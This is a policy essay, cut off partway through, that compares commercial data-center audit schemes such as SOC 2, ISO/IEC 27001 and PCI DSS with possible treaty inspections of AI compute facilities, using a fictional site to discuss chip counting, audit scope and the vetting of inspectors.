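# Commercial Data-Center Audits as a Precedent for Inspecting AI Facilities Under a Treaty

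## What data-center auditors do and what a treaty inspector would need to do

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Most companies that rent computing time in one never see inside it. They rely on commercial auditors, who examine the site and its records and report whether the operator protects what its customers keep there. One audit can serve thousands of customers, and the auditor does not need to read any customer's data.

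States that wanted to limit the development of advanced AI would face a related problem. Each would have to let outsiders into the facilities where its companies train AI models, and would want to keep them from taking the models. No treaty provides for such visits, which so far exist only in researchers' proposals. Commercial audits are the closest existing practice in the same buildings.

Here, an auditor is a commercial examiner whom a company hires. An inspector is a person whom a state or treaty body sends to check compliance with an agreement. The host is the state and the facility operator that receive the inspection.

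Fellgate is a fictional example of the kind of site that both data-center auditors and treaty inspectors would visit. Its government has declared, under an imagined AI agreement, that the site holds 100,000 accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that developers use to train and run AI models. They are installed in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. One firm owns the building and supplies power and cooling, and a cloud company operates the servers. An AI developer rents many of the servers and shares the site with ordinary customers, including a retailer that takes card payments. Customer data at Fellgate includes the retailer's card records and the developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

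### Four schemes

Fellgate's firms would probably hold several audit documents already, because the main schemes cover different things.

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes it as one of a family of services that accountants may offer. An accounting firm examines the safeguards a company says it runs (its "controls") and issues a formal opinion on them. Pierce (2026), a long-standing SOC 2 auditor, insists in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that the result is an attestation, not a certificate. The criteria are general. For example, one requires a company to remove a user's credentials once the user is no longer authorized to log in, but lets the company choose the method. Every audit must cover security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy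 of processing are optional.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews an organization uses to find and address risks to its information. A certification firm issues the certificate, and a recognized body approves and monitors that firm through a process called accreditation.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to cardholder data. At Fellgate it would cover the systems that handle the retailer's card records and any systems connected to them, but probably not the developer's accelerators. The assessor is typically a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) approved by the card industry's council.

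Tier certification covers the building. Uptime Institute, a private company, rates power and cooling from Tier I to Tier IV and says it is the only body licensed to certify designs on that scale. Its *Tier Certification* describes three stages (design documents, the finished building, and operations), and the company promises to analyze every system down to valve positions, where other assessors rely on samples.

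| Scheme | Question it answers | Who performs it | Who pays | How often it recurs | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Do the company's controls meet the accountants' criteria for security and any other category it chose? | A licensed accounting firm | The audited company | Usually every year | Attestation report with the firm's opinion; a Type 2 report adds tests and results |
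| ISO/IEC 27001 | Does the organization manage information security as the standard requires? | An accredited certification firm | The audited company | Three-year cycle with yearly surveillance visits | Certificate |
| PCI DSS | Does the company protect payment-card data as the card industry requires? | A QSA; many smaller companies assess themselves | The audited company | Every year | Report on Compliance, or a self-assessment questionnaire |
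| Uptime tier certification | Can the power and cooling systems deliver the tier the owner wants? | Uptime Institute | The owner or operator | By stage; design awards lapse after two years | Tier award for a named site, phase or room |

The age of a document matters to anyone who relies on it. Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions* sets a two-year limit on design awards. Under its *Tier and Operational Sustainability Certification Terms and Limitations*, an award for a finished building reflects the equipment in place on the day of the visit.

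An auditor under any of these schemes may well look at an inventory of Fellgate's servers, but their conclusion concerns safeguards, management or engineering. The auditor gives no opinion on whether the site holds 100,000 accelerators or on what anyone computes with them.

### SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the company has designed suitable controls and put them in place as of one date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. Pierce thinks a three-month period may add little to a Type 1 and recommends at least six months. The report for ANS (2025), a British managed-services company, is a Type 2 that covers security from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025.

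Suppose the cloud company at Fellgate has a rule that technicians lose access within one business day of leaving. For a Type 1, the auditor would confirm that the rule exists and that someone has set up the process. For a Type 2, the auditor would pick some names from the list of everyone who left during the year and compare their departure dates with the dates their accounts closed. In Pierce's mock example, the sample is 25 people, and two of them kept access for 9 and 16 days. Auditors call such a result an exception and include it in the report, but the overall opinion may still be clean.

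A one-day count of Fellgate's accelerators would be like a Type 1 audit report. It would show what was in the racks that day, but not where the chips went afterwards.

A Type 2 report also has a structure that arms controllers would recognize, in which the audited party makes a written claim and someone else tests it. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on file with the US Labor Department, the report contains the company's description of its system, management's written assertion that the description is fair and the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion with the tests that support it.

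### What an AI agreement would need checked

Two long reports examine what states would have to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, though the views are their own. Both reports assume that the party trying to cheat is a capable state. At a site like Fellgate, their proposals amount to three checks.

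A treaty inspector would need to verify that the declared accelerators are present. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal between visits. They think states could start this immediately, given access. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by how fast it answers servers around the world. That would spare the host a visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

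An inspector would also need to check that the accelerators do what the host has declared. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking whether the developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims, and whether those models have the required properties, such as a given result on a safety test. An inspector could re-run part of a declared training job and compare results. The developer will not hand its code and data to a foreign inspector, so the re-run has to happen on machines that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

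The remaining check is for large undeclared use. Fellgate's 100,000 accelerators supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed declared work for 95% of that, the other 3.6 million chip-hours would equal 5,000 accelerators running continuously. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over multiple months, so a gap of that size, if it persisted, would fall within what they want to detect. Scher and Thiergart also use 5,000 chips as the figure for a site that might join others in a covert training run spread across many sites. The gap could also have an innocent cause, since chips break and sit idle. Baker and colleagues list estimating how much work a cluster can do in practice among the unsolved research problems.

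Inspecting Fellgate cannot show that its government has no secret second site. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for hidden buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many data centers.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six verification layers for these tasks. They say each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover one another's gaps.

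1. Security features inside the accelerators keep logs of what the chips did, for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, which both sides have vetted, copy the data passing between chips so that analysts can look for discrepancies with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, give an independent total against which analysts can add up the declared jobs.
4. Whistleblower programs give staff a protected and narrowly defined way to report violations.
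5. Interviews with staff may expose inconsistent accounts.
6. National intelligence agencies collect evidence by their own means.

The technical layers could be the most precise, but they are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced considerably, and some existing chips may need replacing. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how well those accomplices keep quiet.

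A plain site visit is not one of the six. Scher and Thiergart rely more on visits, arguing that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. This seems right for counting chips but less convincing for establishing what the chips compute, because an inspector with enough access to determine that by looking would also be close to the weights and code.

### Where the talks stand

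Governments are not negotiating inspections of this kind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named for the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides expect to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they have agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The agenda he described does not involve either state entering the other's facilities.

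Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit there that his country opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

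Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that twenty nations, including Germany and Canada, called for an international body to oversee AI in September, and that the United States abstained.

Companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire what the White House calls an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor would monitor model safety, which none of the four schemes does, and would work for the company, not another state.

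### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already has rules for letting foreign inspectors into sites that hold unrelated secrets. It requires states to declare certain chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then check the declarations in person, according to guidance from DESNZ (2016), the UK energy department. A state that suspects a violation can also request a challenge inspection of a specific site in another state. During such a visit, rules known as managed access let the host protect its secrets while still answering the inspector's question.

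The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and offer inspectors a random choice of buildings instead of all of them. The host may also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must allow as much access as it can. Where it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern about compliance by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to hide a violation.

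Some of this would transfer to Fellgate easily. The cloud company could cover the labels that identify customers while inspectors count servers. The presence-or-absence rule suggests a test that reports only whether a workload matches its declaration. Logging off the computers would be harder to transfer. Computers are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but at Fellgate they are what inspectors would be there to examine, so a host that switched off every display would have to provide a great deal of other evidence of compliance.

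The convention also allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its access to the site. Chemical work can leave traces in soil or effluent for that long, but an operator could stop a training run and delete its files within minutes. As of 2021, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, so the rules had not been tested in the situation that most resembles a dispute over AI.

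### A willing client and a state with something to hide

A data-center auditor tests whether a mostly willing client runs the safeguards it describes, while a treaty inspector would test whether a state with reason to hide something has told the truth. The two jobs can therefore need different methods, even when both involve examining the same racks and requesting the same list.

Before the auditor arrives for a SOC 2 examination, the client's management chooses the services, categories, report type and period, and whether to include the suppliers it depends on (KPMG, *SOC2*, 2025). Management also wants the audit to succeed, because customers ask for the report before they sign a contract. Problems usually come from carelessness. Pierce finds more exceptions in access removal than anywhere else, usually because nobody remembered a contractor's account or an old system. The method mostly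 assumes good faith, although clients and auditors do sometimes deceive, and AICPA is looking into allegations about one compliance vendor.

That assumption matters most for the lists auditors sample from. To test departures or software changes, an auditor takes a sample from the full list for the period, which the client supplies. An inspector who sampled from Fellgate's declared inventory in the same way could confirm that every server on it exists. But if the government had left off 625 servers, which hold 5,000 accelerators, none of them could appear in the sample. The inspector would need a source for the total that the host does not control, such as shipping records from the chip maker or a meter on the power supply.

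Refusing to cooperate also has different consequences for a company and a state. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, and the client loses business. A state might gladly accept that outcome. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or could make the refusal itself a violation.

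Fellgate would help an inspector in one respect, because three companies each know something different about the site. The building's owner knows how much power it draws, the cloud company knows which servers it rented to whom, and the developer knows what it ran. For a false declaration to hold up, all three accounts must agree, so more people must keep the secret. However, a government determined to cheat could order all three firms to tell the same story.

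## Setting the boundary of an inspection

Three companies share Fellgate, so an audit of any one of them covers only part of what happens there. The audit's scope sets which sites, systems, people and period the auditor examines. In commercial audits, the audited company decides most of that scope itself. An AI treaty would have to settle whether a host may do the same.

### What management puts into a SOC 2 report

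A SOC 2 examination starts from the system description, in which management describes the service it sells and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data used to provide it. AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) provides the benchmarks that management uses to write the description and the auditor uses to evaluate it.

Digital Realty, like the owner of Fellgate's building, rents out data-center space. Its *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* covers 18 German sites during 2023 and five services: space, physical security, heating and cooling, fire protection, and power. Management excluded customers' own systems and data, as well as everything else the company sells, including internet access and the cables that connect one customer to another.

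Those exclusions would matter a great deal to a treaty inspector, because a training run that spans two sites needs a fast link between them, and the links are outside the boundary. Management also judged two of the security criteria inapplicable, partly because the systems in scope do not send data outside the boundary. That may well be true of badge readers and cooling controls, but it does not cover what customers send out of the same building.

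Management also chooses which of the five SOC 2 categories to cover beyond security. Digital Realty added availability, but ANS, a British managed-services company, covered only security, so its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) contains no opinion on whether the service stayed up.

Management then signs an assertion about the system and its controls. Managers at both companies made the assertion "to the best of our knowledge and belief". Digital Realty limits that phrase to what its Senior Vice President of Global Operations actually knew on the date of the assertion. The assertion could therefore be honest but wrong about something a site manager in Frankfurt knew.

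The auditor gives an opinion on the system that management described and does not judge whether a wider one would have been more useful. ANS's auditor warns that the description serves the common needs of many readers and may leave out things that a particular reader considers important.

### Subcontractors and customers

Most companies depend on suppliers, which SOC 2 calls subservice organizations. Management can handle them in two ways. Under the carve-out method, management names the supplier but leaves the supplier's controls out of its system description, and the auditor does not test them. Under the inclusive method, management includes those controls in the description, and the auditor tests them along with the client's own.

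ANS excluded ("carved out") Microsoft Azure, which hosts its cloud services, from its audit. The audit report lists the controls that ANS assumes Azure runs, such as badge readers, round-the-clock guards and a quarterly review of who may enter, but not the controls Azure actually has. The auditor's opinion on ANS therefore holds only if Azure's controls also worked. To check on Azure, ANS reads Azure's audit reports, and a careful customer of ANS would need to read them too.

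Carving suppliers out of an audit is normal. *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022), by Schellman, the firm that audited Digital Realty, explains that suppliers usually have a SOC report already and do not want the cost of joining someone else's audit. Under the inclusive method, the supplier must let the auditor in, help describe its system and sign its own assertion. Clients tend to choose this method when a supplier is small and has no SOC report. Carving out a supplier has an obvious weakness, since a company is only as strong as its weakest subservice organization, according to ISACA's *Subservice Organization Management*.

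Customers are responsible for some controls. ANS lists seven, including supervising how their own staff use the service and immediately reporting compromised accounts to ANS. The auditor does not test these. Digital Realty lists none because it believes it can keep its promises about the building without its customers' help.

Such a list reminds commercial readers to do their own part. At Fellgate, relying on it would leave the inspection incomplete, because the customer that matters most to a treaty inspector is the AI developer, which knows best what its jobs computed. If the cloud company declared how its accelerators were used on the assumption that the developer kept accurate records, and nobody examined the developer, inspectors could put little trust in the declaration.

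Accountants already have a format without carve-outs in SOC for Cybersecurity, a related examination of an organization's whole security program. Management is responsible for every control in the program, including those that third parties run, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, but it may limit the examination to one system or business unit.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers

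An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate includes a scope statement that names the activities and locations the management system covers. A cloud company could hold a valid certificate that covers only its head office.

The certificate must also identify the organization's Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the organization considers necessary and justifies any omissions from the standard's reference list. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27006-1*, a commentary on the rules for certification firms, points out that an organization can pass without using a single control from that list, since it may design its own or take them from elsewhere. Two certified data centers may therefore have quite different safeguards, and the certificates alone do not show how they differ.

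The rules for certification firms changed in 2024. They now state more clearly how a firm should handle certificates for several sites and changes of scope, and they require it to allow enough audit time to justify extending a certificate (Watkins, 2024, *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*).

ISO27001security objects to tying the certificate to the Statement of Applicability, because an organization that added a control in response to a new risk would then be changing a document its certificate refers to. A treaty would have the same problem. Inspectors need a fixed version of Fellgate's declaration to check against, but if the host could amend it only once a year, it would be out of date after the first delivery of new accelerators.

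### Following the card data

PCI DSS gives the audited company less choice over scope. The assessment covers the people, processes and technology that store, process or transmit card data, which together make up the cardholder data environment. It also covers any system that connects to that environment or could affect its security.

A company can shrink the scope through segmentation, isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest of its network. If the retailer's servers at Fellgate had no network route to the developer's accelerators, the QSA could leave the accelerators out. On a shared, open network, an intruder in the developer's servers might reach the card records, so the QSA would have to consider both the retailer's and the developer's servers. According to *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024), cloud computing makes isolation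 harder to maintain because systems and connections keep changing.

The company has to confirm its scope at least every 12 months and after any significant change. In *Countdown to Compliance*, the assessment firm Tevora lists new hardware and any change to the boundary itself among the events that trigger a new check. According to SECURITM's copy of the requirement, the company must identify every place that holds card data, including file backups and anywhere outside the currently defined environment. It must also justify each environment it leaves out, according to a passage that Cloudaware reproduces. Service providers, which would include Fellgate's cloud company, have had to confirm their scope every six months since 31 March 2025, according to WithPCI's *12.5.2.1 Additional requirement for service providers only*.

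These duties are fairly recent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assessors recorded no firm pass or fail for scoping before version 4.0 of the standard, and many companies neglected it. Others left it to their QSA. Crowe's *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1* explains that under the current version, management must define the scope itself, the assessor must make a separate determination, and the two must document any discrepancy.

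The card industry's council, PCI SSC (2012), also tells companies to check in every annual assessment that the segmentation works, since its adequacy depends on how each network is set up. Companies that the card industry singles out for extra scrutiny face a stricter rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *A3.2.4 If segmentation is used, PCI DSS scope is confirmed as follows*. At least every six months, testers must attack the barriers to confirm that they isolate the card systems from everything outside the scope.

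Scher and Thiergart describe something similar for accelerators, although they do not compare it with PCI DSS. Their proposal, interconnect bandwidth limits, would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text a finished model produces but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could then rule out the group's involvement in any large training run without seeing its code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would have to test the limit, as PCI testers do, because a single hidden cable would defeat it.

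### Who should draw the line

It makes sense for the audited company to set the scope of a commercial audit. Management knows which systems support which service, and customers want an opinion on the service they buy without paying for one on everything else. If every client of Azure insisted on the inclusive method, auditors would test the same badge readers thousands of times. A customer who dislikes the scope can ask for a wider one or choose another provider.

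The arrangement works only for readers who check what the scope leaves out. Digital Realty's report on its German sites does not cover the company's buildings in other countries or its customers' servers, so a tenant's poor security would not affect the auditor's opinion. Large buyers sometimes refuse to accept the boundary a provider has drawn. Under FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, providers must disclose their connections to outside systems, and agency officials examine them closely.

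Unlike a data-center customer, a state cannot switch providers if another state's declaration is too narrow, so the parties to a treaty would need to agree on the boundary beforehand. The treaty could define the facilities it covers, and a facility agreement for each site could specify the rooms, entrances and equipment open to inspectors. Chemical and nuclear inspection bodies already negotiate similar documents for individual sites.

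The host's declaration would resemble management's assertion, except that the host would also be claiming completeness. ANS's management made claims only about the system it chose, not about the rest of the company. A host that declared 100,000 accelerators at Fellgate would also be claiming that Fellgate held no others.

Two features of SOC 2 assertions would be dangerous in a declaration. If a government declared its accelerators to the best of one official's knowledge, it could later blame any gap on that official's ignorance. If it made the figure conditional on the operators' records being right, as ANS's assertion is conditional on Azure's controls, nobody would be answerable for the total. An agreement could prevent both problems by holding the state responsible for the whole declaration and having the building owner, the cloud company and the developer each sign for their own part.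 This would be the inclusive method, except that suppliers would have a duty to cooperate instead of a choice.

Letting the host alone set the scope seems untenable, because it could exclude whatever it wants to hide. But a boundary fixed entirely by treaty text would become outdated. If the text covered only halls with more than 1,000 accelerators, for example, a state could build halls with 900. Drafters also cannot foresee the layout of every site, and the host has a legitimate interest in keeping inspectors away from work unrelated to AI.

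PCI DSS offers a workable way to divide responsibility for setting the boundary. The treaty would define what brings a room or system into scope, starting with the presence of accelerators. The host would map its sites against that definition and justify each exclusion, and inspectors could test any exclusion they doubted. The host would also have to report changes such as new accelerators, a move between halls or a new outside cable. The treaty could not copy the card industry's reliance on each company to search for card data outside its declared environment, because a host with something to hide would not search thoroughly.

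### The whole site or the AI halls

The next choice is whether to draw the line around all of Fellgate or only around the halls where the declared accelerators stand.

The narrower boundary would keep inspectors away from the retailer and the other ordinary customers, who have no part in the agreement and may not want foreign officials near their equipment. It would also shorten visits and give the host fewer grounds for delay. But the 625 undeclared servers from the earlier example could then be placed in an ordinary customers' hall, where no inspector would go.

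The accelerator servers would not be hard to find for inspectors who could enter. If each server drew 10 kilowatts and a rack held four, the servers would fill about 156 racks and draw roughly 6 megawatts. Each rack would draw 40 kilowatts, several times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers, so inspectors could pick out likely racks from power readings and a walk down the aisles, without reading any customer's data. Protecting information within the inspection's scope needs its own rules, but checking whether accelerators are present requires fairly little.

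The whole site is therefore the right boundary for counting accelerators, and the AI halls are the right boundary for checking what the accelerators compute, provided that inspectors have confirmed there are no accelerators elsewhere on the site. Shared equipment complicates this split. O'Reilly's *Appendix F Definitions*, from a guide to a sister scheme for supply chains, notes that systems sharing infrastructure overlap even though their boundaries differ. If the power supply and main network equipment at Fellgate serve every hall, inspectors would need access to them under either boundary.

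States could avoid much of this by requiring companies to put large numbers of accelerators in separate buildings. The outer wall would then be the boundary for both questions. A power meter there would measure only the power used for AI work, and inspectors could watch a limited number of doors and cables. No retailer would be inside, so the host could not refuse entry on the grounds of a retailer's privacy.

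The objections to separate buildings concern cost and coverage. Cloud companies often put accelerators close to ordinary servers because the same customers use both, and moving the chips out of existing mixed sites would be expensive. A rule for new large sites would be easier to accept. Inspectors would also still have to check other data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect that states will need to define which chips count as AI chips and confirm by inspection that an excluded site holds few or none of them. They add that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring, in case several of them share a covert training run. Separate buildings would make declared sites easier to inspect, but finding undeclared chips would be about as hard as before.

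### What a carve-out would hide at Fellgate

Suppose the facility agreement covered the cloud company and the developer but carved out the building's owner and the ordinary customers' halls. The justification would be that the owner only supplies power and cooling and that the halls contain no AI work. Both arguments would be routine in a SOC 2 audit. The table lists what inspectors could then miss and a rule that would close each gap.

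| Carved out | What inspectors could miss | Rule that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's power supply | Electricity use too high for the declared servers | Inspectors may meter every supply to the building, including backup generators |
| Owner's loading dock | Accelerators that arrive or leave between visits | The owner gives delivery and removal records directly to inspectors, and cameras cover every exit |
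| Owner's floor plans | A powered hall that nobody declared | Inspectors may enter any space with enough power and cooling to run accelerators |
| Owner's cable routes | A fast link to another site, for a joint training run | The owner declares the capacity of every outside line, and inspectors may trace any of them |
| Ordinary customers' racks | Accelerators missing from the inventory | No hall is exempt from the count, but inspectors there look only for accelerators |
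| Ordinary customers' contracts | A developer that rents chips through another firm | The cloud company declares every customer above a set number of accelerators and who ultimately uses them |
| Links between halls | Hidden accelerators working on the developer's jobs | The host shows that the halls' networks are separate, and inspectors test the separation |

The rules for the owner should be fairly easy to agree on, because they concern equipment and records that reveal little about anyone's computing, and because the owner has no AI models of its own to protect. Precise power readings, however, could reveal something about the developer's work.

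The ordinary customers would be harder to bind because they never agreed to an inspection. The cloud company could write the right of entry into its contracts, as ANS does with its customers' duties, and give existing tenants time to accept or leave. Some would leave, perhaps including banks or government agencies whose own rules forbid such visits. The company could offer them space in a building without accelerators, where inspectors would only need to confirm that none had been brought in.

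## Choosing, vetting and paying the people who inspect

A facility agreement would settle which rooms at Fellgate inspectors may enter. The host government would also want to know who the inspectors are, and the other parties would want assurance that the inspectors report what they find. Each commercial scheme has rules on who may examine a client, and some of those rules would suit treaty inspectors. But the rules mostly guard against incompetence and loyalty to the client, while the host government would worry more about loyalty to a rival government.

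### Accountants

Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report. In the United States, each state licenses its own accountants, who typically must earn a degree, pass a national exam and gain supervised experience. These requirements don't cover how data centers work, so professional standards require the firm to assemble a team with the necessary skills. Technology staff supervised by a licensed accountant do much of the testing.

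The AICPA's code of conduct requires the firm to be independent of the client, both in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable observer. Staff on the engagement may not own shares in the client, the firm may not make management decisions for it, and the fee may not depend on the opinion. The firm may advise the client on its controls, as long as the client's managers make the decisions.

Every three years, another accounting firm reviews a selection of the audit firm's finished work and grades its quality control as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The firm under review normally picks and pays its reviewer, which is an obvious weakness. AICPA took steps in 2026 to tighten the review program. Inspection teams could review one another's files similarly. But the files on Fellgate would contain some of the host's secrets, so the host would want the same say over the reviewers as over the inspectors.

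### Certification firms and the bodies that watch them

Firms that issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates work under two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all certification of management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for information security. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), the aim is for firms to work "in a competent, consistent and impartial manner" so that other countries will accept their certificates. An annex sets out the knowledge and skills each role requires.

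A certification firm may not sell advice on management systems, which is stricter than the rule for accountants. If it has carried out internal audits for a client, the accepted safeguard under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 27006-1 also bars a firm from reviewing the security of a client it certifies, but specifies no period, so the ban could be permanent, as ISO27001security points out. Whoever decides whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit. That rule would transfer easily to a treaty, where the inspectors who counted Fellgate's accelerators could report the number and other officials could decide whether it amounted to a violation.

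Anyone can print a certificate, and ISO27001security warns that an organization far from meeting the standard could simply buy one. To guard against this, accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States examine a certification firm's procedures and files and send an assessor to observe some of its audits. Such bodies in many countries recognize one another's decisions.

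Watching an audit in progress can show things that a file review cannot, such as whether the team checked a door or took a manager's word for it. A treaty body could send an experienced observer on some of its inspections. But each observer adds another foreigner to the data hall, so the host might reasonably ask for a cap on numbers.

### Card-industry assessors

The PCI council approves both the assessment company and each assessor. The company must run background checks on its assessors as far as local law allows, carry several kinds of insurance, and tell the client about any products or services it could profit from recommending. Assessors must already hold recognized qualifications in security and auditing, then take the council's training and exam and requalify every year.

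The council can mark a company on its public list as being in remediation, which warns customers that its work has fallen short, or remove it altogether. The council's system is the most centralized of the commercial ones, since one body writes the standard, trains the assessors and can bar them from the work. It is also the closest to how an inspectorate would have to work. An AI treaty would probably need a common course as well, because inspectors trained in different countries might otherwise count accelerators by different rules.

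### The right to object to a person

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification firm must give its client the names of the audit team, and their backgrounds if the client asks, early enough for the client to object to a member and for the firm to change the team. The firm only has to act on a valid objection. Fellgate's cloud company would have a good case if it learned that a team member had recently worked for a competitor, but a poor one if the person had merely been strict the year before. A client who disagrees with the firm's decision can hire another firm.

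The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a similar right with different limits. The inspectorate sends every member state a list of its inspectors. A state can refuse anyone on the list in writing within 30 days of acknowledging it, which bars that person from inspections on its territory. The state does not have to justify the refusal. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a state has been notified of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from the team.

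The convention therefore gives states broader grounds for objecting to inspectors than ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives audit clients, but much less freedom over when to object. The broad grounds let a state object without explaining in public why it suspects a chemist of spying, and the timing limits make it harder to use an objection to delay a visit while the state clears a building. For challenge inspections, the team may not include nationals of either the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state may propose an observer, and if the accused state turns that person away, the final report records the refusal.

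A state could still abuse the right by refusing the inspectors it had most reason to fear. If an AI inspectorate had 400 people on its list and only 40 understood large training clusters, a host could exclude all of those specialists by refusing a tenth of the list. Under the convention, the head of the inspectorate can take the matter to the executive council if refusals leave too few inspectors. An AI treaty would do better to set a limit for each specialty beforehand, for example by letting a host refuse at most a quarter of the cluster specialists.

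### What would reassure a state that fears spies

Commercial rules require auditors to be independent of the client but not of a government, because commercial clients seldom have to think about that risk. An accountant who owns no shares in Fellgate's companies, has never worked there and sells them no advice could still be an intelligence officer, or an honest professional whose government later orders them to describe what they saw.

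The fear that inspectors will spy has a basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The inspections relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments, and the reports did lasting damage to the inspections' reputation for neutrality.

Some commercial checks would help a little. An employer's background check can turn up a criminal record or false qualifications, but Fellgate's government would not trust one done by an American or Chinese employer and would want time to do its own. Disclosure rules would be more useful if they covered past work for armed forces and intelligence services, current government contracts and security clearances, as well as financial interests. A state could lie about these, but if the lie came to light, it would discredit every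 other inspector the state had nominated.

Insurance would not help much. A QSA's insurer may compensate a client for a careless assessor, but no payment would make a model's stolen weights secret again. The threat of removing an inspector is also a weak deterrent, since someone sent to steal weights needs to succeed only once.

Watching inspectors would probably do more to prevent spying than vetting them. If inspectors entered the AI halls in pairs from different countries, a spy would need the partner's help or would have to act unnoticed by both the partner and the host's escort. The host could also supply or examine the inspectors' equipment, though the inspectors would then want a way to check that the host had not tampered with it. None of these measures would stop inspectors from remembering what they saw. This limits what any vetting rule can achieve, and it is a reason to decide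 what inspectors may see before debating who should be chosen.

### The Gujarat trial

Vetting also doesn't establish whether an examiner has a reason to tell the truth. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required its highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hires and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested what happens when plants no longer hire and pay their auditors.

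Gujarat's rules already included many of the safeguards described above. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certification of anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what it cost to take and analyze the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

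The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
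3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

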